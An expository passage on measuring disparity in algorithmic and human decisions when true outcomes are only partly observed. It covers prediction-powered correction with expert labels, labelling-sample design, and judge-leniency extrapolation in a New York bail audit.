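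Rambachan and colleagues, two of whom had worked on that method, later studied what happens without the assumption, using personal loan applications to a large Australian bank. When they ignored hidden information, a benchmark credit score seemed more accurate for higher-income applicants than for lower-income ones. They then calculated how strong the hidden information would have to be for this difference to disappear among all applicants. An auditor can ask people who know the bank whether hidden information that strong is believable.

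The assumption remains common in 2026. Ulichney and Coston's method relies on it, though they also test how sensitive the results are when it fails. Liu and colleagues study the best combinations of accuracy and fairness that any algorithm could achieve with given inputs. If outcomes are missing at random, a large enough sample determines these combinations exactly, but without any assumption about how people were selected, the data give only a range. Liu and colleagues warn that figures based on observed outcomes could mislead regulators checking for the "appropriate" accuracy that the EU's AI Act requires of high-risk systems, and courts considering less discriminatory alternatives.

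### Measuring disparity over time

An organization that audits itself every year has another problem, which is that its past decisions determine which outcomes are in its data today. Valdrighi and colleagues study this in a simulation in which a lender repeatedly approves and rejects applicants. The lender's decisions also change applicants' later circumstances, and it learns whether applicants can repay only if it approves them.

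Finding no disparity among approved applicants doesn't guarantee that there is none among all applicants. Suppose that 80% of applicants in one group and 60% in another could repay a loan. The lender approves half of each group, choosing carefully enough that 90% of the borrowers in each group repay. The gap in ability to repay is then zero among borrowers but 20 percentage points among all applicants.

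Valdrighi and colleagues therefore keep the real outcomes of approved applicants and predict the rest. The resulting error depends on rejection rates, as in the court with groups W and B, so a lender can change the measured disparity just by rejecting more people from one group. An algorithm trained to minimise measured disparity might do this without treating anyone more fairly. To guard against this, Valdrighi and colleagues require both the measured disparity and the error from the predictions to be small. For two of their three fairness measures, keeping the measured disparity and the error each below 2.5 points would guarantee a true disparity of no more than 5 points.

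The lender can't observe its prediction error on people it rejected, so it estimates that error from people it approved, including in earlier rounds, and gives more weight to those whose characteristics are common among the rejected. This works badly for types of applicant the lender has hardly ever approved, so the proposed algorithm's objective rewards approving some of them to find out whether they repay. In tests on partly simulated data, the algorithm achieved about the same fairness as one given every true outcome.

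The simulated lender based its decisions only on each applicant's recorded characteristics and group, so ignorability held by design. A real bank could come close to this by automating its decisions and randomising some of them. But if its early data came from loan officers who met the applicants, the weights for those years would be wrong, and pooling that data with later rounds would let what the officers knew but didn't record affect the new estimates.

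## Correcting the estimate with a sample of true outcomes

An auditor who can get true outcomes for a random sample of cases doesn't have to assume ignorability. Experts determine the outcome of each sampled case, whatever the original decision was. The auditor then uses these outcomes to measure the model's average error and subtracts that error from the estimate. This works only if someone can still determine the true outcome after the decision.

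### Adding the average residual

Suppose a platform uses software to recommend whether to leave up or remove posts that users have reported. An auditor compares 10,000 reported posts in dialect A with 10,000 in dialect B. Here $Y^*=1$ means a post breaks the platform's rules, and $T=1$ means the software recommends leaving it up. The auditor has a separate model that predicts $Y^*$ for every post, and its predictions for dialect B average 0.33.

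Experts review 400 posts drawn at random from group B and find that 40% of them break the rules. The model's predictions for the same 400 posts average 0.34, which is 0.06 too low. The auditor adds this average residual to the average prediction for the whole group:

$$0.33 + (0.40 - 0.34) = 0.39.$$

In general, if group $g$ has $N_g$ members and the experts label $n_g$ of them, the corrected mean outcome is

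$$\hat\mu_g = \frac{1}{N_g}\sum_{\text{everyone in } g} \hat p_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{\text{labelled in } g} (Y_i^* - \hat p_i).$$

This estimate is unbiased however inaccurate the model is. Averaged over all the samples the auditor might have drawn, the mean residual among labelled posts equals the mean residual in the whole group, which is the group's mean outcome minus its mean prediction. Adding the group's mean prediction therefore gives its mean outcome.

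The experts' 40% is also an unbiased estimate, and the auditor could have reported it without using the model. But the sample happened to contain slightly more suspicious-looking posts than the whole group (0.34 against 0.33), so 40% is probably a little high. The corrected estimate adjusts for this difference.

Survey statisticians have long used this formula, which they call the difference estimator. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, extended the idea to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities. For a mean, their 95% interval is

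$$\hat\mu_g \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_e^2}{n_g} + \frac{\sigma_p^2}{N_g}},$$

where $\sigma_e$ is the standard deviation of the residuals and $\sigma_p$ that of the predictions. If these are 0.40 and 0.28 in group B, the standard error is 0.02, and nearly all of it comes from the first term. Predicting outcomes for another million posts would therefore hardly narrow the interval. More labels or a better model would.

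| Predictions for group B | $\sigma_e$ | Standard error with 400 labels | Labels needed for the same precision without a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very accurate | 0.20 | 0.010 | 2,400 |
| As in the example | 0.40 | 0.020 | 600 |
| The same number for every post | 0.49 | 0.024 | 400 |
| Random noise | 0.63 | 0.032 | 240 |

The last row shows that a very bad model can make the interval wider than using the labels alone would. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by multiplying the predictions by a factor chosen to make the interval as narrow as possible. If the predictions are random noise, the factor is close to zero, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the labels.

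The proof that the estimate is unbiased assumes that the model was not trained on the 400 labelled posts. If it was, it may fit those posts unusually well, and their residuals will understate its errors on other posts. An auditor who has no other training data could use half of the labels to train the model and half to correct it, but then each step uses only half of the available information. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, instead divide the labels into several parts, train a model on all but one, and calculate residuals on the part left out. They repeat this until each part has been left out once. They found that this gave narrower and more stable intervals than a single split.

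### Correcting every part of the disparity

The true disparity also depends on the joint moment $\rho_g$, which here is the share of a group's posts that break the rules and that the software would leave up. The auditor corrects it in the same way, after multiplying every prediction and every residual by $T$:

$$\hat\rho_g = \frac{1}{N_g}\sum_{\text{everyone in } g} T_i\,\hat p_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{\text{labelled in } g} T_i\,(Y_i^* - \hat p_i).$$

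Each group needs its own correction, because the model may be accurate for one group but not the other. For example, the model may classify posts in dialect A accurately but miss some insults in dialect B, and the platform's software may miss the same insults and leave those posts up.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the software would leave up | 70% | 60% |
| Average of $\hat p$, all posts | 0.30 | 0.33 |
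| Average of $\hat p$, labelled posts | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Average of $Y^*$, labelled posts | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| **Corrected $\mu_g$** | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Average of $T\hat p$, all posts | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Average of $T\hat p$, labelled posts | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Average of $TY^*$, labelled posts | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| **Corrected $\rho_g$** | 0.10 | 0.15 |

Putting these numbers into the formulas for $\Delta$ gives the following gaps, in percentage points. A positive gap means the software favours group A.

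| | Plug-in estimate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Gap among harmless posts ($Y^*=0$) | 9.6 | 11.9 |
| Gap among rule-breaking posts ($Y^*=1$) | 6.1 | −5.1 |
| $\Delta$ | 8.5 | 6.1 |

The plug-in estimate suggests that the software is stricter with posts in dialect B whether or not they break the rules. The corrected estimate suggests that it is even stricter with the harmless posts, but more lenient with those that break the rules.

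The corrected gap among rule-breaking posts is less certain than the corrected $\Delta$. With residuals of a realistic size, its standard error is about 4 points, compared with a little over 1 point for $\Delta$, because the experts found only 116 rule-breaking posts in group A and 160 in group B. The data are therefore compatible with no gap among rule-breaking posts. The auditor can't combine the standard errors of the numbers in this calculation as if they were independent, because all the numbers come from the same labelled posts. The auditor can instead use the bootstrap, which repeats the whole calculation many times on random resamples of those posts.

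An audit of human moderators uses the same formulas with $D$ in place of $T$. The moderators may have reacted to things that aren't in the model's inputs, such as an image attached to the post. This doesn't bias the corrected estimate, because the experts label a random sample of both the posts that moderators removed and those they left up.

### Refitting the predictions

An auditor can also use the labels to adjust the predictions themselves, instead of correcting the average afterwards. Gao and Gronsbell do this for medical algorithms with a method called Infairness. It uses the group-by-group regressions that meet the zero-residual condition, and adds the algorithm's score and other useful characteristics, such as a patient's age, to their inputs. Averaging the new predictions over the unlabelled patients gives valid estimates of $\mu_g$ and $\rho_g$ with no further correction.

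The choice of regression affects only the estimate's precision. Gao and Gronsbell prove that their estimate has a smaller variance than one based on labels alone if the regression has the right form and its inputs are informative. They can't guarantee this when the form is wrong, but the variance was usually smaller in simulations with 400 labels. These simulations generated outcomes in four ways, some of which the regression could not fit exactly. The estimates had little bias in all four, and the 95% intervals contained the true gap about 95% of the time. Using other patient characteristics as well as the score often improved efficiency further, by 16–37% for some measures in two of the scenarios and by about 10% in the others.

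Gao and Gronsbell's method stayed unbiased even when they replaced the scores with random numbers, and it still gave more precise estimates of some gaps than using the labels alone. For the favourable rate among people with $Y^*=1$, their formulas imply that the variance is smaller by a fraction $\mu_g$, which is 30% if three in ten people have $Y^*=1$. The gain comes from the unlabelled files, which include the algorithm's classification of each person.

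They also ran two audits with real data. One examined software that identifies depression from hospital discharge summaries, using 872 labelled and 28,766 unlabelled patients. The other examined a model that detects enlarged hearts in chest X-rays, using 500 images labelled by radiologists and 64,740 unlabelled ones.

| Audit | Groups | Variance compared with using labels alone | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
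| Depression | White and non-white patients | at least 43% lower | No statistically significant gap |
| Enlarged heart | Women and men | 61% lower for the gap in detection, 49% lower for the gap in false alarms | Possible gap in detection |

Without the unlabelled files, the hospital would have needed about 1,540 labelled summaries instead of 872 to match the precision of the depression audit. Gao and Gronsbell report that a summary can take up to 10 minutes to label, so the method could save more than 100 hours of work. Nobody knows the true gaps in these hospital data, so the evidence that the intervals are reliable comes from the theory and the simulations.

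### When some cases are more likely to be labelled

A simple random sample isn't always the best use of the experts' time. The auditor may want more labels from a small group, or from posts that are hard to classify. This is fine if every post has a known chance of selection that is greater than zero. If $\pi_i$ is that chance and $L_i$ is 1 for labelled posts and 0 for the rest, the corrected mean becomes

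$$\hat\mu_g = \frac{1}{N_g}\sum_{\text{everyone in } g}\left[\hat p_i + \frac{L_i}{\pi_i}\,(Y_i^* - \hat p_i)\right],$$

and multiplying everything inside the brackets by $T_i$ gives $\hat\rho_g$. A post with a 1 in 60 chance of selection counts 60 times if the auditor selects it, so on average each post's residual counts exactly once.

Ignoring the weights can undo most of the correction. In group B, the model's predictions are right on average for the 4,000 posts that the software would remove, but 10 points too low for the 6,000 that it would leave up. Suppose the experts label 300 of the posts it would remove and 100 of those it would leave up. The unweighted average residual is 2.5 points, giving a corrected mean of 0.355. With weights, the 100 labeled posts that would be left up represent all 6,000, so the average residual is 6 points and the corrected mean is again 0.39.

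Statisticians call this estimator doubly robust, or augmented inverse probability weighting. It is the combined estimator from the previous section, but here hidden information can't bias it. In a labelling study, the auditor knows the selection probabilities because they set them, so the estimate doesn't depend on the predictions being right.

Labels obtained in other ways don't have known selection probabilities. For example, a platform may already have expert rulings on posts whose authors appealed. But authors are more likely to appeal if they think they will win, and they don't appeal when their posts are left up. Adding these rulings to the random sample as if they were part of it would bring back the selection problem.

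### Designing the labelled sample

The most detailed advice on spending a labelling budget comes from outside fairness research. *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) estimates how much more remote jobs pay than similar on-site jobs. A language model processed 35,618 LinkedIn postings and flagged those that seemed remote. Farahat then used a labelled sample of 650 postings to correct for the model's mistakes.

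**The sample should cover both sides of the decision.** The usual way to check such a model is to read some of the cases it flags. Farahat's model would have passed this check, since about 95% of the postings it flagged were remote. But it missed more than half of the postings that employers had marked as remote, and these paid better than the ones it caught, so the pay gap looked nearly 40% too small. In the platform example, all of the model's average error is among posts that the software would leave up. If experts reviewed only the posts that the software would remove, they would conclude that the model needed no correction. The auditor should therefore divide the cases into strata by group, decision and predicted outcome, and sample from every stratum.

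**Each group needs enough labels.** If 5% of posts are in dialect B, a simple random sample of 400 will contain about 20 of them, and the standard error of $\hat\mu_B$ will be around 0.1. Fixing the number of labels in each group in advance avoids this, and Gao and Gronsbell confirm that their method remains valid with this kind of sampling. When they simulated only 100 labels, with about 40 in the smaller group, the intervals missed the true value too often. Intervals based on the labels alone did too, so the correction isn't the cause.

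Farahat recommends starting with a pilot of 150–300 cases, spread over the strata in proportion to their size, with at least two in each. The auditor uses the pilot to estimate how much the residuals vary in each stratum, then divides the remaining labels by Neyman's rule. This rule makes the number of labels in a stratum proportional to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its residuals. For 400 labels in group B, the allocation might be as follows:

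| Predicted probability | Posts | Standard deviation of residuals | Labels in proportion to size | Labels by Neyman's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 3,000 | 0.20 | 120 | 65 |
| 0.1 to 0.7 | 5,500 | 0.48 | 220 | 286 |
| Above 0.7 | 1,500 | 0.30 | 60 | 49 |

This allocation reduces the variance of $\hat\mu_B$ by about 10%. In Farahat's simulated audits, the reduction was 6–19% with a fairly good model and 21–42% with a poor one.

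If the main interest is a gap and not a mean, the auditor should replace the residual with its effect on that gap. For the rate among rule-breaking posts, $r_g = \rho_g/\mu_g$, a labelled post contributes

$$\frac{(Y_i^* - \hat p_i)(T_i - r_g)}{\mu_g}.$$

In group B, $r_g$ is 0.385, so a residual has a weight of 0.615 if the software would leave the post up and 0.385 if it would remove it. An auditor concerned about rule-breaking posts should therefore label somewhat more of the posts that the software would leave up and fewer of those it would remove.

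A stratum may contain errors even if a pilot finds none. Farahat uses the "rule of three", under which the error rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ if $n$ sampled cases contain no errors. His largest stratum held some 28,500 postings that the model had not flagged and that contained no words suggesting remote work. At first, each posting he had read there represented about 300 others, so a few undetected remote jobs could have changed his results noticeably. He eventually read 336 and found no remote jobs, so probably fewer than 0.9% of the postings in the stratum were remote.

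The pilot also shows how many labels the audit needs. If $W_s$ is the share of cases in stratum $s$ and $S_s$ the standard deviation there, the number required for a standard error of $\text{SE}$ is

$$n = \left(\frac{\sum_s W_s S_s}{\text{SE}}\right)^2.$$

For a standard error of 0.01 in group B, this comes to about 1,360 labels.

**Hiding the decision from the experts.** An expert who knows that a moderator removed a post may be more likely to think that it broke the rules, which would make the moderator look more accurate. Farahat saw signs of a similar effect in 200 job postings that he read first with the salary visible and later without it. The relationship between pay and whether he classified a job as remote was about three times as steep in the first reading, although the size of this difference is very uncertain with so few postings. In a fairness audit, experts should not see the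 decision, the recommendation or the prediction, and should not learn the person's group if the auditor can conceal it. An auditor cannot hide the dialect of a post, so audits that compare two dialects need experts who understand both.

Hiding too much text causes other errors. Farahat initially deleted every sentence that mentioned pay, and in 6–12% of postings this also removed the statement that the job was remote. He then masked only the pay amounts.

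**The labels also need checking.** The correction moves the estimate towards whatever the experts say. If they wrongly judged 5% of the harmless posts in dialect B to be rule-breaking, $\hat\mu_B$ would be 3 points too high, which is more than its standard error. Extra labels with the same fault would not reduce this error. Official records can also be wrong. Of the postings that Farahat's model flagged as remote but employers had not marked as remote, 86% were remote according to their text.

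Farahat had two readers, a person and a language model, classify postings independently and quote the words that decided each case. They agreed on only 67–73% of postings before discussion, mostly because they understood "remote" differently. A written rule settled those disagreements. When a posting didn't contain the answer, Farahat recorded it as undetermined and calculated the results twice, under two assumptions about such postings. Fairness auditors can do the same with posts that experts can't classify.

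### Auditing people with few expert labels

The correction requires many more expert labels when an organization audits each of its decision-makers separately. With 400 labels per group for each of ten moderators, the experts would have to review 8,000 posts. Dong and colleagues propose a method that uses one small set of expert-labelled cases for everyone, even if none of the moderators saw those cases. The method predicts what each person would have decided in the labelled cases, instead of predicting the true outcomes of the cases that person did decide.

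This method measures bias as the gap between groups in how often truly qualified people receive favourable decisions, so $Y^*=1$ is the good outcome here. The calculation has four steps.

1. For each decision-maker, train a model on their past decisions.
2. Choose a cut-off for each group so that the number of favourable predictions is a fixed multiple, $c$, of the number of favourable decisions the person actually made. This keeps errors introduced in training from looking like the person's own bias.
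3. Apply the model to the expert-labelled cases.
4. Calculate the gap in favourable predictions among those whom the experts judged to qualify, and divide it by $c$.

Dong and colleagues tested this on four public datasets covering income, credit-card default, promotion at work and hospital readmission. They kept the real characteristics of the people in the data but simulated the expert labels and the decisions. In each test, ten simulated decision-makers approved about 95% of qualified men and roughly 50% to 90% of qualified women, so the true gaps ranged from about 5 to 45 percentage points. The table gives the average error in the estimated gap, in percentage points, across the datasets and types of bias they tried.

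| Method | 100 expert labels per group | 400 expert labels per group |
|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues' method | 5–13 | 3–9 |
| Model trained on the expert labels | 8–17 | 5–14 |
| Comparing selection rates | 12–25 | 12–25 |

The new method had a smaller average error than the model trained on expert labels in 62 of 64 settings, and the difference in the other two was not statistically significant. It always did better than comparing selection rates, even though Dong and colleagues had made qualified people equally common in both groups, which favours that comparison. With errors of this size, an auditor can identify the most biased decision-makers but cannot establish that a particular decision-maker has a gap of 5 points.

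The theory assumes that each person's model has the right mathematical form. The method seems to tolerate moderate errors in the models, judging by simulations that violated this assumption. Its other assumptions were tested less. The expert labels must be correct, and each decision-maker's cases and the expert-labelled cases must be random samples from the same population. The sampling assumption would fail if, for example, a moderator specialised in difficult posts.

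The proof also requires that the person's actual decision adds no information about the true outcome once we know the model's prediction. Like ignorability, this assumption can fail when the decision-maker has information that isn't in the data. Suppose a moderator looks at attached images that aren't in the data and understands those from group A better. The model can't reproduce this advantage, so the estimated gap will be too small. The simulated decision-makers used only recorded characteristics, so the tests don't show how large this error could be. If experts can label a random sample of the cases that a moderator actually decided, it is safer to correct the estimate directly.

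### Outcomes that no expert can supply

None of these methods can fill in the missing outcomes in a bail audit, because no expert can find out what a detained defendant would have done if released. A panel of retired judges could estimate the risk or say whether they would have released the defendant, but the audit is meant to check those kinds of predictions and decisions. Treating them as true outcomes would build the panel's errors into the correction. Lending audits have the same problem, because no expert can find out whether an applicant whom a bank turned down would have repaid the loan.

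Only a randomised decision could supply these outcomes. If a court used a lottery to release some of the defendants whom its judges wanted to detain, those released would form the labelled sample, and each defendant's probability of selection would be known. Suppose judges detain 3,000 of the 10,000 defendants in a group and a lottery releases 150 of them. If 60% of those released commit misconduct, the standard error is 4 percentage points for the misconduct rate of the detained but 1.2 points for $\mu_g$, because the court already has outcomes for the other 7,000 defendants.

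A bank could run such a lottery with small loans, accepting that some borrowers would default. Few courts are likely to agree to one, because they would have to release people whom a judge considers dangerous and keep detaining others who differ from them only in the result of the draw. But many courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges are more lenient than others, so chance already affects who is released.

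## Correcting the estimate with randomly assigned decision-makers

When a rota assigns cases to judges, an auditor can use the differences in the judges' release rates in place of a release lottery. Arnold and colleagues worked out how to estimate the unknown numbers in an audit from these differences, without expert labels and without assuming ignorability.

Suppose a judge received a random sample of defendants and released them all. The misconduct rate among her defendants in each group would be an unbiased estimate of that group's mean outcome, $\mu_g$, because no outcomes would be missing. No real judge releases everyone, but an auditor can measure how the misconduct rate among released defendants changes from stricter judges to more lenient ones, and extrapolate the trend to a release rate of 100%.

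### Extending the line to a release rate of one

In a hypothetical court, four judges hear random samples of defendants from the same group. The last column shows how many of the defendants whom the court's algorithm recommended for release were released and committed misconduct.

| | Release rate | Misconduct, as a share of the released | Misconduct after a release recommendation, as a share of the released |
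|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 60% | 22% | 17% |
| Judge 2 | 70% | 25% | 18% |
| Judge 3 | 80% | 28% | 19% |
| Judge 4 | 90% | 31% | 20% |
| **Line extended to** | **100%** | **34%** | **21%** |

Out of every 100 defendants, judge 3 releases 80, who commit 22.4 cases of misconduct, and judge 4 releases 90, who commit 27.9. The ten extra releases bring 5.5 extra cases, a rate of 55%, compared with 28% among the people judge 3 released. The 55% rate reflects everything the judges noticed in court, including what no clerk wrote down, so a model trained on the files couldn't have found it. Under the straight-line assumption that the pattern continues, releasing the last ten defendants would bring 6.1 more cases, so the estimate of $\mu_g$ is 34%.

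An audit of the judges needs no other unknown number. For an audit of the algorithm, the auditor repeats the exercise with the last column to get the joint moment $\rho_g$, the share of the group who would commit misconduct and whom the algorithm would release. In symbols, if $D_j=1$ means that judge $j$ would release the defendant, the auditor calculates

$$\pi_{jg} = \Pr(D_j=1 \mid G=g), \qquad m_{jg} = E[Y^* \mid D_j=1, G=g], \qquad r_{jg} = E[T\,Y^* \mid D_j=1, G=g]$$

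for every judge and group, fits one curve to $m_{jg}$ and another to $r_{jg}$ as functions of $\pi_{jg}$, and reads off their heights at $\pi=1$. These are the estimates of $\mu_g$ and $\rho_g$, which go into the formulas for $\Delta$.

### Auditing an algorithm in New York

Arnold and colleagues applied this method to 595,186 bail cases heard in New York City between November 2008 and November 2013. The cases involved 367,434 white or Black defendants and 268 judges who each heard at least 100 cases. The judges released 73% of the defendants.

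The algorithm was a gradient-boosted decision tree, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, each trained to reduce the errors of the earlier ones. The researchers trained it on released defendants, using 38 characteristics such as age, charge and criminal history, but not race, ethnicity or gender. It recommended release when predicted risk was below a cut-off, which they set so that it would release 73% of defendants, the same share as the judges released.

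They fitted three kinds of curve and preferred a local linear one, which gives most weight to the judges nearest the point of interest. This curve gave mean risk estimates of $\mu_W = 0.346$ for white defendants and $\mu_B = 0.436$ for Black defendants. (The paper's text describes this difference as 0.9 percentage points, but the estimates differ by 9.0.) The joint moments were much closer, at $\rho_W = 0.226$ and $\rho_B = 0.213$. The resulting $\Delta$ was 7.9 points in favour of white defendants, with a standard error of 0.7, or about three-quarters of the 10.4-point raw gap in recommendations.

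It is easy to check this result. White defendants made up 47.8% of the cases, so an overall release rate of 73% and a gap of 10.4 points imply recommended release rates of about 0.784 and 0.680. Among people who would commit no misconduct, the rates are

$$\frac{0.784-0.226}{1-0.346} = 85.3\% \ \text{(white)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.680-0.213}{1-0.436} = 82.8\% \ \text{(Black)},$$

and among people who would commit misconduct they are

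$$\frac{0.226}{0.346} = 65.3\% \ \text{(white)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.213}{0.436} = 48.9\% \ \text{(Black)}.$$

The overall misconduct rate is 0.393, so

$$\Delta = 0.607 \times 2.5 + 0.393 \times 16.5 \approx 8 \text{ points},$$

which matches the published figure apart from rounding. About four-fifths of it comes from defendants who would commit misconduct. The algorithm treats harmless defendants from the two groups almost alike, but it gives white defendants who would miss court or be rearrested a much better chance of release than their Black counterparts. An auditor who looked only at harmless defendants could have missed the disparity.

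But that breakdown is much less reliable than $\Delta$. The next table repeats the calculation with the estimates from the other two curves. The gaps and $\Delta$ are in percentage points.

| | Straight line | Quadratic | Local linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\mu_W$, $\mu_B$ | 0.338, 0.400 | 0.319, 0.394 | 0.346, 0.436 |
| $\rho_W$, $\rho_B$ | 0.207, 0.202 | 0.215, 0.160 | 0.226, 0.213 |
| Gap where $Y^*=0$ | 7.5 | −2.3 | 2.5 |
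| Gap where $Y^*=1$ | 10.7 | 26.8 | 16.5 |
| Published $\Delta$ (standard error) | 8.6 (0.3) | 8.0 (1.1) | 7.9 (0.7) |

With the straight line, slightly more than half of the disparity comes from harmless defendants. With the quadratic, the algorithm favours harmless Black defendants. $\Delta$ is nearly the same with both because errors in $\rho_g$ largely cancel out. If the estimate of $\rho_B$ is one point too low, the estimated gap is 2.3 points too large at $Y^*=1$ and 1.8 points too small at $Y^*=0$, but $\Delta$ changes by less than 0.2 points. An auditor can therefore be fairly confident about the average, $\Delta$, but should be cautious about the two gaps that make it up.

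The same four moments also allow other comparisons of the algorithm's decisions by race. Among defendants it would release, about 29% of white and 31% of Black defendants would commit misconduct. Among those it would detain, about 56% of white and 70% of Black defendants would do so if released. Someone who compared only these rates might conclude that the algorithm was too lenient with Black defendants. The COMPAS dispute involved the same disagreement between fairness measures, which arises here even though the estimates account for everyone in jail.

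The result doesn't depend on the complexity of the algorithm. Arnold and colleagues also tried an ordinary regression with a handful of inputs, modelled on a risk score that several American states use. At the same release rate, its $\Delta$ was 6.7 points out of a raw gap of 9.1.

### Auditing the judges

In their companion study of the judges' own decisions, Arnold and colleagues found a gap in release rates of 6.8 percentage points after adjusting only for the court and the time of the hearing. The counts in the study's online appendix give the following rates.

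| | White | Black | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 76.5% | 69.7% | 6.8 |
| Would commit no misconduct | 85.5% | 83.1% | 2.4 |
| Would commit misconduct | 59.4% | 52.4% | 7.0 |

Averaging the last two gaps with weights of 0.607 and 0.393 gives a $\Delta$ of 4.2 points, or 62% of the raw gap, which the researchers describe as about two-thirds. The rest of the raw gap reflects the higher misconduct risk among Black defendants. This estimate uses the local linear curve. The other two curves both give a $\Delta$ of 5.4 points.

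An auditor can get the same answer by weighting the released defendants. In group $g$, each one who committed misconduct gets a weight of $\bar\mu/\mu_g$, and each one who didn't gets a weight of $(1-\bar\mu)/(1-\mu_g)$. The weights for Black defendants are therefore 0.90 with misconduct and 1.08 without, and those for white defendants are 1.14 and 0.93. The weights give both groups the same mix of outcomes, and the gap in weighted release rates is $\Delta$.

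Random assignment makes it possible to audit individual judges. Every judge faces the same pool of defendants, so the auditor estimates $\mu_W$ and $\mu_B$ once and applies the same weights to each judge's records. Arnold and colleagues estimated that 87% of the judges had a positive $\Delta$. Stricter judges tended to have larger disparities, and newly appointed judges tended to have smaller ones. Judges with a large disparity in the earlier half of their cases also tended to have one in the later half, so the differences between judges were not just noise.

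Controlling for criminal history and type of charge as well would have been a mistake, because some of the disparity operates through them. For example, judges may give prior arrests too much weight, and Black defendants may have more of them. Adding these controls removes that part of the disparity from the measurement, and it lowered the estimate from 4.2 points to 3.5.

At the same overall release rate, the algorithm's $\Delta$ is 7.9 points, nearly twice the judges' 4.2, and it exceeds the judges' under all three curves. Replacing these judges with this algorithm would probably have widened the racial gap among defendants with the same true outcome, even though the algorithm does not use race as an input.

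### How much selective labels mattered

The corrected estimate differed by 1.2 points from the estimate based only on released defendants, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Arnold and colleagues concluded that selective labels could bias the measured disparity only slightly in this setting.

This is reassuring about New York, where judges released most defendants. In both groups, the recorded outcomes cover about 85% of the defendants who would not commit misconduct and more than half of those who would. The people missing from the records can change each group's average only by a limited amount, and a similar change in both groups has little effect on the gap.

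Neither fact holds in general. Suppose an algorithm recommends approval 40 percentage points less often for people without a recorded outcome than for people with the same true outcome who have one. If 85% of people with that true outcome have it recorded, using only the records overstates their approval rate by 6 points. If only 20% do, as might happen at a selective lender, it overstates the rate by 32 points. When the errors are that large, they have to be very similar in the two groups being compared for the estimated gap between them to be accurate.

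The 1.2-point figure for New York concerns a comparison among released defendants, so it does not apply to audits that fill in missing outcomes with predictions. In a later study of nearly the same cases, *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) trained a conventional risk model on released defendants and applied it to everyone. The model's average prediction was 31.1% for white defendants and 34.1% for Black defendants, compared with the extrapolated 34.6% and 43.6%. Using the model's averages as the mean outcomes in the audit of the judges would give a $\Delta$ of about 6.5 points instead of 4.2, which would attribute nearly all of the raw gap to the judges. The audit would also find a gap of 10 points among harmless defendants, where the corrected estimate is 2.4.

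This calculation is rough because the two samples differ slightly. The model also leaves out race, and including it would remove part of the error. But the calculation shows that the error depends on how the auditor handles missing outcomes, as well as on how many are missing.

### Building an algorithm without the gap

If an auditor can estimate how the true outcome relates to race and to each input, a developer can use the same estimates to design the algorithm. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025), in *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, did this for risk scores that are a weighted sum of recorded characteristics, as many bail scores are. They measured the gap in average scores between Black and white defendants with the same true outcome. Because the score is a sum, so is the gap:

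$$\text{score gap} = \sum_k \Gamma_k\,\beta_k.$$

Here $\beta_k$ is the weight of characteristic $k$ in the score, and $\Gamma_k$ is how much more common that characteristic is among Black defendants than among white defendants with the same true outcome. Suppose $\Gamma_k$ is 10 percentage points for prior felony convictions, perhaps because of past policing, and a conviction adds 0.08 to the score. Convictions then contribute 0.8 percentage points to the gap.

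The remedy is to subtract $\Gamma_k$ from characteristic $k$ for every Black defendant before fitting the model. The adjusted characteristics no longer differ between groups at a given true outcome, so weighted sums of them don't differ either. Estimating $\Gamma_k$ requires the average of $Y^*$ and the averages of its products with race and with each characteristic. The researchers extrapolated each of these averages across judges, as they had for $\mu_g$ and $\rho_g$.

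The 2024 manuscript reports results for 567,687 cases. The conventional model's scores were 2.5 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same true outcome. Nearly all of its 12 inputs contributed to this gap. The adjusted model had no gap, and its mean squared error was 12.1% lower, a combination that Arnold and colleagues describe as rare.

In this city, the gain in accuracy came from correcting for selective labels. Refitting the model to the extrapolated averages, without changing the racial gap, reduced the error by about 12.5%. Removing the gap then increased the error slightly. But correcting for selection had almost no effect on the gap itself. When the researchers built the adjusted model from released defendants alone, the remaining gap was only 0.2 points and not statistically significant.

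The researchers measured the gap with the same estimated averages they had used to remove it, so the zero is only limited evidence that the gap is gone. If the extrapolation is wrong, some of the gap remains. A zero gap in average scores also doesn't guarantee equal release rates at a particular cut-off, although the disparities in release recommendations were fairly small.

The adjusted model also has to use each defendant's race and give different scores to people with identical files. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that this could expose the model's users to claims of disparate treatment, the legal term for intentional discrimination. Someone who thinks the fair rule is a single cut-off on accurate risk estimates would reject the adjustment for a similar reason.

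### Conditions for the method

**Random assignment.** The method compares judges, so they must see similar defendants. If lawyers could steer risky clients towards lenient judges, misconduct would rise too steeply with the release rate and the auditor would overestimate $\mu_g$. In New York, supervisors draw up a rota for each courthouse, and defendants usually appear soon after their arrest, which leaves little room to choose a judge. Arnold and colleagues tested whether a judge's leniency was related to defendants' age, sex, charges and past record. The relationships were tiny and, taken together, not statistically significant, although the test for Black defendants came fairly close to significance (p = 0.10). They also found no relationship between leniency and which cases dropped out of the data because of early dismissal.

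The assignment was random only among cases in the same courtroom and shift at the same time of year, such as Wednesday nights in one Brooklyn courtroom in January 2012. The researchers therefore adjusted every judge's rates for place and time. This adjustment assumes that place and time change every judge's rates by the same amount. The results were similar when the researchers estimated the disparity separately for each borough. They were also similar when each judge's rates could drift over time, but the standard errors were then so large that the data were compatible with no disparity.

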